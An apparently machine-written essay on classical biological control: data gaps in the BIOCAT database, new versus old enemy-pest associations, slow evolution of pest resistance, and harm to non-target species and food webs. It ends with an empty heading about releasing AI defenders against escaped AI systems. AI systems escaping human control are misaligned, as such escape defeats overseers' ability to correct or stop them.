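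Many results are missing. Several countries have introduced parasitoids against the coffee berry borer over the decades, and the outcome is still unclear in some of them. The outcome is also unknown for about 30% of the agents released against leaf-mining flies that attack vegetables. Researchers probably publish successes more readily than failures, which would make the published success rates too high. Counting every missing result as a failure has the opposite effect, so it is hard to tell whether BIOCAT's rates are too high or too low overall.

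In the corrected version of BIOCAT, 11% of introductions have no full species name, and some early entries are as vague as "mixed coccinellids" (ladybirds). Only 9.5% of the introductions without a full name are reported to have established, but some of the others may have established without anyone being able to recognise them.

Records can also be wrong about which agent controlled a pest. For decades, researchers thought the cactus moth controlled the prickly pear *Opuntia stricta* in South Africa. Panta and colleagues cite a 2020 reassessment that attributes the control to a cochineal insect. This affects the search for useful traits, because the moth's caterpillars feed inside the cactus, while the cochineal insect sucks sap from the outside.

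Even the basic totals can be wrong. A 1992 analysis of BIOCAT reported that 421 pest species were under control. This was apparently the number of successful programmes, with the same pest counted again in each country or area. The true number was less than half that, but the error went uncorrected for more than 20 years.

The repeated use of proven agents makes it hard to tell whether the method has improved. In BIOCAT, rates of establishment and control rose from the 1950s to the 1990s, when more than half of introductions led to establishment. Better research before release probably helped. But the number of pests controlled for the first time anywhere has fallen since the 1970s, so some of the improvement may come from repeating old successes in new countries. Seehausen and colleagues found no overall improvement in their region over a century. Reuse also affects comparisons between places.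 Schwarzländer and colleagues partly attribute the high rates of heavy impact in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean to agents that had already worked elsewhere.

### The rhodesgrass mealybug, checked decades later

The rhodesgrass mealybug (*Antonina graminis*), probably from Asia, was already a serious pest of Texas rangeland when people first found it there in 1942. Entomologists released the wasp *Neodusmetia sangwani*, from India, in Florida in 1957 and Texas in 1959. The wasp reportedly reduced the mealybug by 68.8% in Texas and by 50 to 83% in the Rio Grande Valley, and the case became a textbook success. The wasps were still abundant in Florida surveys up to 1991, but nobody had published field data from Texas for about 40 years.

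In 2005, Chantos, Vinson and Helms did a follow-up survey, which they reported in *Distribution and Abundance of Parasites of the Rhodesgrass Mealybug, Antonina graminis* (2009). They collected mealybugs at 13 roadside sites in Texas in July and again in October, and at 16 sites further east in October. At most sites they took about 100 mealybugs and kept them in tubes for at least 30 days to see whether any wasps emerged.

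*N. sangwani* emerged at only six of the 29 sites, five of them in Texas. At the Texas sites with parasitoids, 1.6 to 15% of the mealybugs had been parasitised. Another wasp, which is probably native, appeared at four sites. The mealybug seemed common and was often abundant.

One likely reason is that female *N. sangwani* cannot fly. The wasp spreads on its own at an estimated 0.8 kilometres a year, so it would have covered only about 37 kilometres in the 46 years after its release in Texas. The Texas programme distributed it by aeroplane, but people apparently never released it in several of the other states in the survey. Its absence there shows the programme's limited reach and is not evidence that the wasp had stopped controlling the pest.

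The red imported fire ant may be another reason. This invasive species collects the mealybug's honeydew and often builds soil shelters over the insects. Mealybugs are more common near the ants' colonies, and Chantos and colleagues mention unpublished evidence that the ants protect the mealybugs from the wasp.

The survey gives strong reason to doubt that the wasp controls the mealybug across the south-eastern United States, but it does not show that control has failed where the wasp is present. Chantos and colleagues did not measure mealybug density, and low parasitism alone is weak evidence of failure, since *A. lopezi* succeeded against the cassava mealybug despite low parasitism. An exclusion experiment like those in Africa, at sites with and without fire ants, could show how much control the wasp still provides.

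## Whether shared evolutionary history helps, and whether pests evolve resistance

Most programmes look for agents in a pest's home range. But two of the most effective agents ever released, myxoma virus and the cactus moth, had not evolved with their targets. The virus was far deadlier to European rabbits than to its original host, which suggests that a lack of shared history can sometimes make an agent more effective.

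### The argument for new associations

David Pimentel, an entomologist at Cornell University, argued in 1963 that enemies with no previous contact with a pest would control it better than enemies that had evolved with it. Hokkanen and Pimentel (1984), in *New Approach for Selecting Biological Control Agents*, looked for this effect in the record of past introductions and found that the success rate was about 75% higher for new associations between enemy and pest than for old ones. This difference is relative, so if 10% of old associations succeeded, about 17.5% of new ones would.

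Hokkanen and Pimentel attributed the difference to the balance that evolves between long-associated species. Hosts that resist an enemy leave more offspring, so over thousands of generations the enemy does less damage. A new enemy meets a host that has not evolved defences against it. They concluded that new associations should be preferred when choosing agents.

New associations could also work against native pests, which make up 60 to 80% of all pests according to *New Associations in Biological Control* (Hokkanen and Pimentel, 1989). A native pest already lives among the enemies it evolved with, so any additional enemy has to come from another species or region. This has sometimes worked. *Classical biological control of insect pests of trees* (Kenis, Hurley and colleagues, 2017) cites an Asian wasp introduced against the sugar cane borer in Barbados and later in much of tropical America,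 and a wasp from the United States that controlled a native moth in Colombia.

UC Riverside's *Discovery, Importation and Colonization of New Natural Enemies* supports the argument with examples of accidental invasions, including chestnut blight and the cottony cushion scale, neither of which had evolved with the trees it devastated in the United States. These examples show how much damage a new enemy can do, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because people remember the destructive invaders and rarely record the many that did little harm.

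### Problems with the count

Goeden and Kok (1986), in *Comments on a Proposed “New” Approach for Selecting Agents*, objected that Hokkanen and Pimentel's evidence on weeds relied too heavily on insects that attack cacti, which are not typical weeds, and that several of the supposedly new associations were not new. They thought new associations offered few opportunities against weeds other than cacti. Later data support the point about cacti, since introduced agents have at least partly controlled every targeted cactus.

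It is difficult to classify an association as new or old because an enemy that is new to a pest species may have evolved with the pest's relatives. The cactus moth had evolved with other prickly pears, so it could already break through a cactus's skin and digest it, whereas an insect with no history on any cactus would probably have starved.

A single success rate also combines two steps, since an agent must establish before it can control anything. Jeff Waage and David Greathead, the compiler of BIOCAT, reviewed the record in 1988. According to *Biological control a century of pest management*, which cites their review, people had established more than 1,000 natural enemy species against about 300 insect pests, and about 40% of those enemies had provided significant success, a rate that excludes enemies that never established.

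The following invented figures show why this matters.

| Association | Introductions | Established | Controlled the pest | Success among established | Success among all introductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 12% |
| New | 100 | 20 | 9 | 45% | 9% |

Here, new associations do better once established but worse overall. An enemy that has never met the pest may fail to recognise it, or its young may die inside the pest, so it would not be surprising if fewer such enemies established. Researchers also reject many of these candidates in the laboratory, so the record of releases omits those failures.

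In their 1989 paper, Hokkanen and Pimentel repeated their analysis with newer data and concluded that their approach was ecologically and statistically sound. An independent team could still classify the cases differently, so the question remains open.

### New associations that form without a release

When an invasive insect arrives, native parasitoids sometimes begin to attack it. Most of these unplanned new associations provide little control. Kenis and colleagues describe the horse-chestnut leaf miner, a moth that has invaded central and western Europe, where dozens of parasitoid species attack it without any apparent effect on the damage it does.

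The birch case bearer, a European moth that invaded North America, allows a more direct comparison. In Europe, 24 parasitoid species kill 40 to 70% of the insects. In North America, 28 parasitoid species kill only 5 to 16%, the opposite of what we would expect from Hokkanen and Pimentel's argument.

One exception is the ambermarked birch leafminer, a European sawfly that became a severe pest in central Canada in the 1970s. Its numbers crashed in the 1990s because of a parasitoid that probably came from another host in North America, since nobody has found it on the leafminer in Europe. But Kenis and colleagues conclude that such control is unpredictable and usually inadequate.

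These cases show that a lack of shared history is no advantage by itself. They are not a fair test of deliberate introductions, though, because researchers can search the world for an unusually effective new enemy.

### The Canadian programme against native pests

Canada tried this approach on a large scale. In the late 1940s, a government laboratory in Ontario had surplus parasitoids that it had reared to control the European spruce sawfly. Entomologists released some against other forest pests, many of them native. Most of these small efforts failed.

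A more careful programme ran from 1981 to 1996, when Canadian researchers and CABI looked in Europe for enemies of about a dozen native tree pests. They released hardly any agents and controlled none of the pests. Marc Kenis, who worked on the programme, and his colleagues describe the dilemma the researchers faced. If Europe had no close relative of the Canadian pest, the available enemies were either too specialised to attack it or too unspecialised to release safely. If Europe did have a close relative, its enemies were very similar to those already attacking the pest in Canada, so a new parasitoid would have competed with the native ones and might have displaced them.

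The programme therefore shows how hard it is to find a suitable new enemy but gives little evidence of how well one would work after release.

Host range is also a problem for new associations more generally, because an enemy collected from one species and released against another must be able to live on at least two. Hokkanen and Pimentel argued in 1989 that new associations were as specific and as safe as old ones, but Kenis and colleagues think most past successes against native pests would be impossible today because the agents attacked too many species. Bugwood Network quotes Alfred Cofrancesco, who chaired the federal committee that reviews proposed weed agents, as saying that permission to release a foreign enemy against a native weed in the United States was highly unlikely.

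Pathogens may be more promising. Kenis and colleagues cite an analysis in which introduced pathogens and nematodes established equally often against native and foreign insects. A virus from Malaysia controlled the rhinoceros beetle, a palm pest, both where the beetle was native and where it had invaded.

### Where the dispute stands

Many researchers still prefer old associations. *A review of non-microbial biological control strategies against the Asian longhorned beetle* describes general agreement that some of the most effective enemies of a foreign pest evolved with it. But shared history does not guarantee success. *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions*, a 2026 review, cites work on four invasive stink bugs in North America that found researchers may often overestimate how much egg parasitoids slow a pest's population growth.

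Shared history with the pest's host plant may matter too. Kenis and colleagues found that 21.0% of introductions against insects on introduced trees led to satisfactory control, compared with 4.9% against insects on native trees. They suggest that an enemy may work better when the pest is feeding on the plant it evolved with. But a few failed programmes on native trees, each with many agents, could also explain the gap. Counting each pest only once gives rates of 35.8% and 20.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

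The evidence does not support a general preference for new associations. Searching the pest's home range first is sensible, mainly because enemies there can already live on the pest and are more likely to be specialists. A new association is worth considering if that search fails, especially if the candidate is a pathogen or the target is a cactus. A better test would compare old and new associations against the same pests in similar places and count every failure.

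### Why resistance to natural enemies is usually slow

If old enemies do less damage because their hosts have adapted to them, pests should also adapt to introduced enemies. Hundreds of insect species have evolved resistance to insecticides, often within a few years. Yet introduced parasitoids were still controlling the California red scale after about 80 generations and the cassava mealybug after up to 110.

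The ecologists Robert Holt and Michael Hochberg examined this contrast in *When Is Biological Control Evolutionarily Stable (or Is It)?* (1997). One of their explanations is that selection for resistance to natural enemies may be weak. In the Nicholson-Bailey model, each host in a steady population leaves an average of one surviving offspring. If a fully resistant host would leave two, resistance only doubles its success. An insecticide that kills 95% of insects gives fully resistant ones a 20-fold advantage.

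The table shows how long resistance would take to spread from one host in a million to half the population if λ is 2, resistant hosts have resistant offspring and the number of parasitoids stays the same. The last assumption is reasonable only while resistant hosts are rare.

| Source of selection and type of resistance | Advantage per generation | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Insecticide that kills 95%; full resistance | 20-fold | About 5 |
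| Parasitoid; full resistance | 2-fold | About 20 |
| Parasitoid; resistance halves the risk of each attack | 1.41-fold | About 40 |
| The same partial resistance, with 40% of hosts in a refuge | 1.29-fold | About 54 |
| The same partial resistance, with no refuge but 10% fewer offspring | 1.27-fold | About 57 |

A refuge slows the spread of partial resistance because hosts that parasitoids cannot reach gain nothing from being resistant. Resistant insects may also have fewer offspring, for example if their immune systems use energy that could have gone into producing eggs. In this example, partial resistance would not spread at all if it reduced the number of offspring by more than about 29%.

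Selection can be much stronger while an enemy is still driving the pest down, as myxoma virus did to rabbits in the 1950s.

Holt and Hochberg also considered whether pests might lack the genetic variation needed to evolve resistance. An invasion often begins with a few individuals, which carry only some of the gene variants found in the native population. Selection can also vary over time, so that resistance helps in years when the enemy is common but is only a disadvantage when the enemy is rare.

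Unlike insecticides, natural enemies can evolve too. If some wasps can overcome a new defence, they leave more offspring and their ability spreads. A pest may also face several enemies at once, and a defence against one may not work against another. A weevil that hides deep in the grass to avoid a wasp might be easier for a ground beetle to catch.

Resistance may also be more common than the record suggests. Few programmes measure parasitism for decades, so a gradual decline could easily go unnoticed or be blamed on bad weather.

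### The larch sawfly

The larch sawfly (*Pristiphora erichsonii*) is a relative of wasps, and its larvae strip larch trees of their needles. Gordon Hewitt, Canada's chief entomologist, began a campaign against it during an outbreak in eastern Canada. Between 1910 and 1913, his staff imported sawfly cocoons from Britain that contained the parasitoid wasp *Mesoleius tenthredinis* and set them out in infested forests in Ontario, Quebec and Manitoba. By 1919 entomologists regarded the programme as a success.

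By 1957 the wasp was no longer effective. Sawfly larvae were encapsulating its eggs, surrounding each one with blood cells that stopped it from hatching.

The sawfly's resistance may have arrived with the wasp, although it looks as if it evolved over several decades. Hewitt's staff had not screened the imported cocoons properly, and probably introduced a European strain of the sawfly that could already encapsulate the wasp's eggs. The wasp would then have killed the susceptible sawflies and left the resistant strain to replace them. Natural selection would still explain the loss of control, but Canadian sawflies would not have had to evolve a new defence. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

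The sawfly's origin is also uncertain. In 1974 the entomologist H. R. Wong argued that it had lived in North America long before the programme, and signs of old outbreaks in tree rings support him. If he was right, the British wasp and the Canadian sawfly were a new association, and the wasp worked because the native sawflies had no defence against it. On this account, the wasp later failed because it met European sawflies, which had evolved with it. That would be a striking example of what Hokkanen and Pimentel proposed, but it depends on two unproven claims about where the sawflies came from.

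Researchers later found a European population of *M. tenthredinis* whose eggs the resistant sawflies did not encapsulate, and released it in Canada. They introduced another parasitoid, *Olesicampe benefactor*, which looked promising until a hyperparasitoid began attacking it. Sawfly numbers collapsed in the late 1970s before anyone had fully assessed either wasp. The European wasps show why a search for an agent should include several populations of the same species, since one may overcome a defence that defeats another.

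### The Argentine stem weevil

There is stronger evidence from New Zealand that resistance can evolve after a release. The Argentine stem weevil (*Listronotus bonariensis*) is a South American beetle whose larvae tunnel through the stems of ryegrass, the country's main pasture grass. In 1991 researchers released *Microctonus hyperodae*, a South American wasp that lays its eggs in adult weevils. The wasp and the weevil were an old association, and at first the wasp controlled the weevil well across the country.

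In *Intensified agriculture favors evolved resistance to biological control* (2017), Tomasetto and colleagues analysed 21 years of field data from 196 sites and found that parasitism had fallen by 44%. They estimated the resulting damage to pasture at about 160 million New Zealand dollars a year. Elevation, local climate and the number of wasps released did not explain the decline.

People released the wasp in different places in different years, but parasitism began to fall about seven years, or 14 weevil generations, after each release. A run of bad weather or a national change in farming is an unlikely explanation, because either would have affected all the sites at the same time.

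Timing alone cannot show whether the weevils or the wasps had changed, since a gradual deterioration in the wasps would also start from the date of release. In a field experiment, parasitism was significantly lower on perennial ryegrass, which farmers grow throughout New Zealand, than on neighbouring plots of the less common Italian ryegrass. A general decline in the wasps' ability should have affected both grasses, so the weevils may have evolved some way of avoiding wasps that works better on perennial ryegrass, such as hiding. But the grass might also affect parasitism without any evolution, so the experiment is not conclusive by itself.

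One proposed cause is that the weevil reproduces sexually and the wasp asexually. Sexual reproduction creates new combinations of genes in every generation, while the wasp's daughters closely resemble their mothers, so the wasp population has less variation for selection to act on. Casanovas, Goldson and Tylianakis modelled this difference in *Asymmetry in reproduction strategies drives evolution of resistance in biological control systems* (2018) and found that it could allow a sexual host to evolve resistance faster than an asexual parasitoid could respond.

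Genetic evidence is consistent with this explanation. *Genetic Diversity in Invasive Populations of Argentine Stem Weevil Associated with Adaptation to Biocontrol* (Harrop and colleagues, 2020) found high genetic variation among weevils from ten sites but little difference between the sites, which suggests that weevils move and interbreed widely. A useful gene variant could therefore spread quickly. The survey did not identify genes for resistance.

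Tomasetto and colleagues also blame the uniformity of New Zealand's pastures. Where one grass covers most of the farmland, weevils have few places to escape the wasp. In a more varied landscape, susceptible weevils could survive in refuges and breed with resistant ones, which would slow the spread of resistance. The pastures also contain few other natural enemies, so a defence against this one wasp is especially valuable to a weevil.

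These causes are hard to separate because the asexual wasp and the uniform pasture occur together throughout the country. Other programmes offer a rough comparison. The cassava mealybug reproduces without males, while its parasitoid reproduces sexually, so the parasitoid probably has the evolutionary advantage. The cottony cushion scale mostly fertilises its own eggs, while the vedalia beetle reproduces sexually. Both pests have remained under control for far more generations than the weevil did, even though cassava and citrus can also cover large areas. This fits the idea that the mode of reproduction matters, but these systems differ in many other ways, including how the enemies find and kill the pests.

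## Harm to other species, direct and through the food web

Mongooses and wolfsnails are generalist predators, and they ate many kinds of native animals. Agents with narrower diets have also done harm, either by attacking relatives of the target or by changing the food web around it. Host-range tests can identify the risk of direct attacks before a release, but they cannot detect effects that pass through the food web.

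### A weevil on native thistles

Larvae of the weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* live in thistle flower heads and eat the seeds. Entomologists brought the weevil from Europe to North America in the late 1960s to control musk thistle and other European thistles that had invaded grazing land. Surveys in Europe had already found it on several genera of thistles, but the rules did not require tests on native plants (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, 2019). Researchers tested only one native thistle, and only to see whether adult weevils would feed on it.

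According to *Phylogeny of Cirsium spp. in North America*, the weevil's larvae did better in European tests on musk thistle than on thistles of the genus *Cirsium*, which helped persuade researchers to choose it. This preference did not protect North America's many native *Cirsium* species. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, think the weevil probably attacks about 28 native thistles.

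The best evidence of harm concerns Platte thistle (*Cirsium canescens*), a sparse plant of the Great Plains. The ecologist Svata Louda and her colleagues reported in 1997 that weevil larvae were significantly reducing seed production in native thistles. Native flies that feed in the same flower heads were also scarcer where weevils were common. Seed-eating insects seldom control weeds, but Platte thistle is vulnerable to them because each plant flowers once and dies, so the population depends on its seeds. Its numbers have declined locally, and population models predict that the weevil will hasten its extinction.

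A second European weevil, *Larinus planus*, reached the United States by accident, and people then spread it to control creeping thistle. Canadian researchers tested it on five native thistles, judged that it was unlikely to attack native species, and released it in 1990. It now feeds on several native species, including Pitcher's thistle, which the United States and Canada both list as threatened.

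### A fly on native moths

*Compsilura concinnata* is a parasitic fly from Europe. Entomologists first released it in New England in 1906 against the spongy moth (then called the gypsy moth), whose caterpillars strip trees of their leaves. The fly is a generalist and has attacked about 200 native species of moths and butterflies. It has several generations a year, and some of them need other caterpillars because the spongy moth has only one generation, whose caterpillars are gone by late summer.

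In an experiment published in 2000, Boettner and colleagues put 500 newly hatched caterpillars of the cecropia moth, a large native silk moth, on trees in Massachusetts forests. None became a moth. In separate groups of young caterpillars, the fly caused 81% of the deaths. Wild caterpillars may be more scattered and harder to find, but the experiment shows the fly could kill enough of them to reduce a population.

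Museum records offer less direct evidence. *Are pollinating hawk moths declining in the Northeastern United States?* analysed 112 years of specimens and found declines in eight of the 21 species with enough records. Two of the eight were pests of tobacco and tomatoes, which farmers in the region now grow much less. Among the other species that fly at night, five of the six whose caterpillars feed on trees or vines in summer had declined, compared with one of the nine that feed on low-growing plants or are active only in spring. This pattern fits the fly's habits, but changes in habitat or in where people collected moths could also explain it.

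The fly also seems to have helped control another invader, the browntail moth, whose hairs cause rashes. A full account must weigh that benefit against the loss of native moths.

### Testing from close relatives outward

Host-range tests for weed agents now follow a method that the entomologist A. J. Wapshere described in 1974. Researchers test the weed's closest relatives first, then other plants in its family, then more distant plants. A specialist insect recognises its food by features that related plants often share, so if it rejects the close relatives, it will probably reject the distant ones too. The record mostly supports this, as Hinz and colleagues found that 76% of known cases of attack on other plants involved the target's own family. Most of the remaining cases either were brief feeding by hungry insects that had destroyed the target nearby or dated from releases before 1960.

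Relatedness is less useful for predicting which species within a genus will be harmed. *Phylogeny of Cirsium spp. in North America* found no link between a native thistle's place in the family tree and whether *L. planus* attacked it. Tests showing that a few species in a genus are safe are therefore weak evidence about the untested species.

Choice tests can miss a risk to other plants, because an insect may reject a plant only because it prefers the target weed beside it. Researchers used only choice tests for *Bruchidius villosus*, a seed beetle released against broom, and concluded that tree lucerne was safe, but the beetle later attacked it in the field. An insect that is ready to lay eggs when the weed has no pods may find only other plants available, so Hinz and colleagues recommend offering the insect one plant at a time in tests.

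No-choice tests can exaggerate the danger to other plants. In cage tests in South Africa, three leaf beetle species intended for use against invasive nightshades developed on aubergine and several native plants. Yet nobody had recorded any of them as an aubergine pest in its home range, and South Africa approved them. One, *Leptinotarsa texana*, now damages its target heavily across the country. The only known attack on another plant was in a private aubergine patch.

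Before about 1960, researchers left many weed agents untested or checked only whether they would eat crops. Over the next 30 years they tested more of each weed's relatives, but usually species from the weed's home region. From about 1990 they increasingly tested plants native to the area where the agent would be released. New laws encouraged this, including Australia's Biological Control Act of 1984 and South Africa's Environment Conservation Act of 1989. In the 1990s, US agencies began applying a 1970 environmental law to biological control.

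Rules for agents against insects generally came later, with Australia and New Zealand the first to change their laws, in the 1990s. Choosing which species to test is also harder, because many parasitoids search a particular habitat or plant and attack unrelated insects there. Researchers therefore need to test insects that live alongside the target as well as its relatives.

### How often agents cause direct harm

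Suckling and Sforza found no known harm to other species from 91.6% of 512 agents used against weeds. They graded the direct damage from the rest on a five-step scale, from minimal to massive, and called damage significant only if it affected a plant's population. Thirty-nine agents had caused minimal or minor damage, such as feeding that the plants recovered from. Four had caused significant damage: the cactus moth, *R. conicus*, *L. planus* and another thistle weevil, *Trichosirocalus horridus*.

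The review counts only *R. conicus* and *T. horridus* as deliberately introduced to the places where they did harm. That leaves out the cactus moth's deliberate release on Nevis.

Hinz and colleagues searched more unpublished reports and found more attacks. Two older surveys give comparable figures for other groups of agents. Hawkins and Marino (1997) covered parasitoids in North America, and Funasaki and colleagues (1988) covered introductions to Hawaii.

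| Agents | Number | Known to affect or attack other species | Known or likely to reduce those species' populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weed agents worldwide, Suckling and Sforza | 512 | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Weed agents worldwide, Hinz and colleagues | 457 | 13.1% | 0.4% |
| Parasitoids in North America, Hawkins and Marino | 313 | 16% | Not reported |
| Agents in Hawaii, Funasaki and colleagues | 243 | 22% | Not reported |

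The 0.4% consists of two agents, *R. conicus* and *L. planus*. Hinz and colleagues discuss the cactus moth's harm in Florida separately because nobody released it there.

In a 2009 review, Marc Kenis and others found measured harm to native biodiversity from only eight of the more than 2,000 natural enemies introduced worldwide against insects. Few researchers had looked for such harm, so the low count is weak evidence that it is rare.

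Spillover attacks matter much less than sustained ones. In spillover, agents attack a related plant near the target but cannot persist on it alone. Hinz and colleagues classed 44% of their cases as spillover and knew of none that had reduced a plant's population. They classed another 33% as sustained attack, in which agents can live on the related plant without the target.

Agents released against weeds seem to have become safer. The share of releases followed by any attack on other plants fell from 14.8% up to 1960 to 5.3% in 1991–2008, and the share of agents causing sustained attack fell from 12% to 1%. Better tests probably explain much of this, but newer agents have also had less time to spread and reach other plants.

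The overall rates also include agents that died out and so could not have harmed other species for long. Hinz and colleagues recorded nontarget attacks after 8.0% of 1,517 releases. In the world catalogue, agents established after about 63% of weed releases, so the rate of nontarget attack among established releases is probably closer to 13%.

### What the tests missed

Hinz and colleagues report only four cases in which researchers tested a plant and judged it safe, but the agent attacked it after release. None of these attacks did serious harm. In another 58 unpredicted attacks, researchers had not tested the plant. These figures suggest that choosing the wrong plants to test has been a bigger problem than getting wrong test results.

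But they slightly overstate how good the tests were. In 21 cases that count as predicted, researchers had evidence that an agent might attack a plant but underestimated how much damage it would do. Predicting that an insect will feed lightly on a rare plant is not much use if the insect destroys most of the plant's seeds. Nineteen of the 21 cases involved *R. conicus*, *L. planus* and *T. horridus*, three of the four agents that Suckling and Sforza linked to serious harm.

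Lack of monitoring is a larger source of doubt. New Zealand probably checks the agents it releases against weeds more thoroughly than any other country, yet by 2018 its researchers had systematically surveyed only 33 of 50. They knew of eight that attacked other plants, which is 16% of all 50 but 24% of those surveyed. Elsewhere, many records come from chance observations.

Both reviews argue that people would probably have noticed serious harm to plants. That is reasonable for a large or closely watched species, but less so for a small moth that few people can identify. *Compsilura* had been in New England for more than 90 years before Boettner and colleagues published their experiment. The claim that over 99% of weed agents have caused no serious harm therefore means that nobody has found such harm, and often that nobody has searched carefully for it.

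### Introduced parasitoids in Hawaiian forests

Laurie Henneman and Jane Memmott collected caterpillars in a remote forest on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, reared them and recorded which parasitoids emerged. They used the results to build a food web of the native moths and their enemies. In 2001 they reported that 83% of the parasitoids from native moths belonged to species introduced for biological control. Another 14% belonged to species that had arrived accidentally, and only 3% were native.

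All the biological control species found on native moths in the survey came from releases before 1945. That suggests later introductions were safer, though newer species may have had less time to reach the forest. The survey shows how thoroughly the introduced wasps had entered the food web, but not how far they had reduced the moths or displaced native parasitoids, because nobody had made a similar survey before the wasps arrived.

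Two parasitoids an entomologist brought from Texas in 1942 to control a sugar cane pest now attack *Udea stellata*, a native Hawaiian moth. Kaufman and Wright asked whether scientists could have predicted this. Published records of both wasps came from farmland and grassland, so the most optimistic forecast assumed that they would never meet the moth in its forest and shrubland habitats. The forecast was wrong because the lack of records from forests did not mean that the wasps would not go there. The same method gave reasonable predictions when it used thorough data from a biocontrol agent's home range.

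The moth is an important food for some Hawaiian birds, so heavy parasitism could harm them indirectly.

### Gall flies that feed mice

The best-documented indirect effect involves spotted knapweed, a European plant that has invaded dry grassland in western North America. In the early 1970s, entomologists introduced two species of *Urophora*, small flies whose larvae form galls in knapweed flower heads. The flies have stayed on their intended hosts and greatly reduce seed production. But knapweed produces more seeds than it needs, so it kept spreading, and the flies became extremely abundant.

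The larvae stay in the dead flower heads from September to June, when other food is scarce. Deer mice climb up to eat them, and in winter the larvae make up 85% of the mice's diet. Deer mice carry Sin Nombre virus, a hantavirus that causes a lung disease fatal in 38% of human cases.

Pearson and Callaway (2006), in *Biological control agents elevate hantavirus by subsidizing deer mouse populations*, compared places with a lot of knapweed to places with little at eight sites in western Montana. They trapped mice each spring from 2001 to 2003 and tested their blood for hantavirus antibodies. In most years, infested plots had more than 400 fly larvae per square metre.

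Mice were about twice as common on plots heavily infested with knapweed in 2002 and 2003, but not in 2001. A drought in 2000 had kept many plants from flowering and cut the number of larvae by 70%, but knapweed covered about as much ground in 2001 as in the next two years. The mice therefore seem to have responded to the larvae rather than to the plants' shelter.

Mice with antibodies were more than three times as common on heavily infested plots. The share of mice with antibodies also seemed higher, but the difference could be due to chance. More infected mice may raise the risk to people, but the study measured only infection in mice.

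A field experiment supports the link between the flies and the mice. For *Mitigating Exotic Impacts* (2008), Pearson and Fletcher tracked mice on four plots for five years. In May 2000, a helicopter sprayed half of each plot with a herbicide that kills knapweed, and therefore the flies. Mouse numbers were similar on both halves before spraying, but afterwards the sprayed halves had half as many mice as the unsprayed halves. Mouse survival was lower on the sprayed halves, but breeding did not change. Spraying also altered the vegetation, but this could not explain the decline.

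The extra mice can harm native plants too. Pearson and Callaway (2008) found that deer mice, which generally avoid knapweed seeds, ate the seeds of a native grass and a native wildflower, arrowleaf balsamroot. Where herbicide had reduced mouse numbers, the mice ate fewer native seeds and did less to stop balsamroot from establishing. The flies may therefore have helped knapweed by feeding an animal that eats its competitors.

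These effects may not last. Some researchers think control of knapweed improved about 30 years after the flies established, once the store of seeds in the soil had run down. If knapweed becomes scarce, the flies should too.

### When the loss of the target does harm

Removing a pest can also harm species that have come to depend on it. The southwestern willow flycatcher nests in saltcedar, also called tamarisk, so the *Diorhabda* beetles released to control the plant can destroy the bird's nesting places. Host-range tests would not reveal this harm because the beetles never attack the bird.

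The overall effect on flycatchers is uncertain. Birds also eat the beetles, and Suckling and Sforza found no published evidence that defoliation had caused nests to fail. They classed the threat as hypothetical in 2014 and noted that the beetle had not caused the lack of native trees. The effect depends largely on whether willows grow back before the saltcedar dies, so planting willows first would be a sensible precaution.

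Another weed may also take the target's place. After a beetle reduced St John's wort in the western United States, invasive grasses and yellow starthistle increased in some areas. A programme does harm if the replacement weed is worse than the original, even if the agent attacks nothing else.

The decline of rabbits had similar consequences in Europe. In Britain, the caterpillars of the large blue butterfly live in the nests of a red ant that needs warm soil under very short grass. After myxomatosis killed most of the rabbits in the 1950s, the grass grew taller on many sites and the ant disappeared. The butterfly was extinct in Britain by 1979. Farmers had also stopped grazing some of this land, so myxomatosis was not the only cause. Conservationists later restored grazing and brought in large blues from Sweden.

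The Iberian lynx lives mainly on rabbits, which are native to Spain and Portugal. Myxomatosis spread to them from France, and rabbit haemorrhagic disease followed in the late 1980s. By the early 2000s only about 100 lynx remained. Hunting, road deaths and habitat loss also contributed to the decline. Captive breeding and rabbit restoration have since helped raise the lynx population above 2,000.

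### Why an ineffective agent can be the riskiest

Pearson and Callaway conclude that a safe agent must have a specialist diet and also suppress the pest enough that its own numbers fall. An effective specialist becomes scarce along with its target, so it offers little food to other animals, but one that establishes without controlling its target can remain abundant indefinitely and keep feeding predators and parasitoids.

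In a similar case in Australia, a seed-eating fly became abundant on the invasive shrub bitou bush but did little to reduce it. The fly supports parasitoids that also attack native seed-eating insects. Ecologists call this apparent competition, because the fly's abundance harms the native insects through a shared enemy rather than through competition for food.

The argument is persuasive for harm that depends on an agent's abundance, but not for every kind of harm. Saltcedar beetles and myxoma virus caused indirect harm because they were effective. Abundance seems to matter less for whether an agent directly attacks other plants. Hinz and colleagues recorded such attacks after 46 of 336 releases (14%) in which the agent became abundant, and after 39 of 316 (12%) in which it was less abundant.

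The argument would also be hard to turn into a strict rule, because researchers cannot reliably predict which agents will work. A more practical lesson is to avoid releasing one weak candidate after another in the hope that together they will eventually control the invasive species. People have introduced 13 insect species against spotted knapweed, and each could become a new food source or competitor in the grassland.

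### The cost of caution

Many biological control researchers think regulators now worry too much about harm. Introductions of insects against other insects peaked between the 1950s and the 1970s and have fallen since the 1980s. Hinz and colleagues write that approval for new weed agents is becoming harder to obtain even after rigorous tests, especially in the United States. Kaufman and Wright call Hawaii's rules overly restrictive. These researchers are defending their own field, but refusing a release also does harm, because the weed keeps spreading and landowners may use herbicides that kill native plants too.

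Caution explains only part of the decline. Since the Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992, countries have had greater control over the export of their native species, and some programmes have struggled to get permission to collect agents. Recent introductions may also be missing from the databases.

If approving the cassava mealybug's parasitoid had taken as long as approving the wasp used against the spotted wing drosophila, African farmers would have lost many more harvests. But the cane toad's quick release in Queensland shows that urgency is a poor reason to skip tests altogether.

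New Zealand's regulators weigh an agent's expected benefits against its risks, rather than considering risk alone. Under a law that took effect for new organisms in 1998, they approved agents against 11 weeds and four insects in about 15 years, a faster rate than in other countries. This approach makes sense because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Regulators must still compare farmers' savings with possible losses of native species, which have no market price. The comparison is easier when the pest itself threatens wildlife, as the cottony cushion scale did in the Galápagos, because the benefits and the risks then both concern native species.

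## Releasing AI defenders against escaped AI systems

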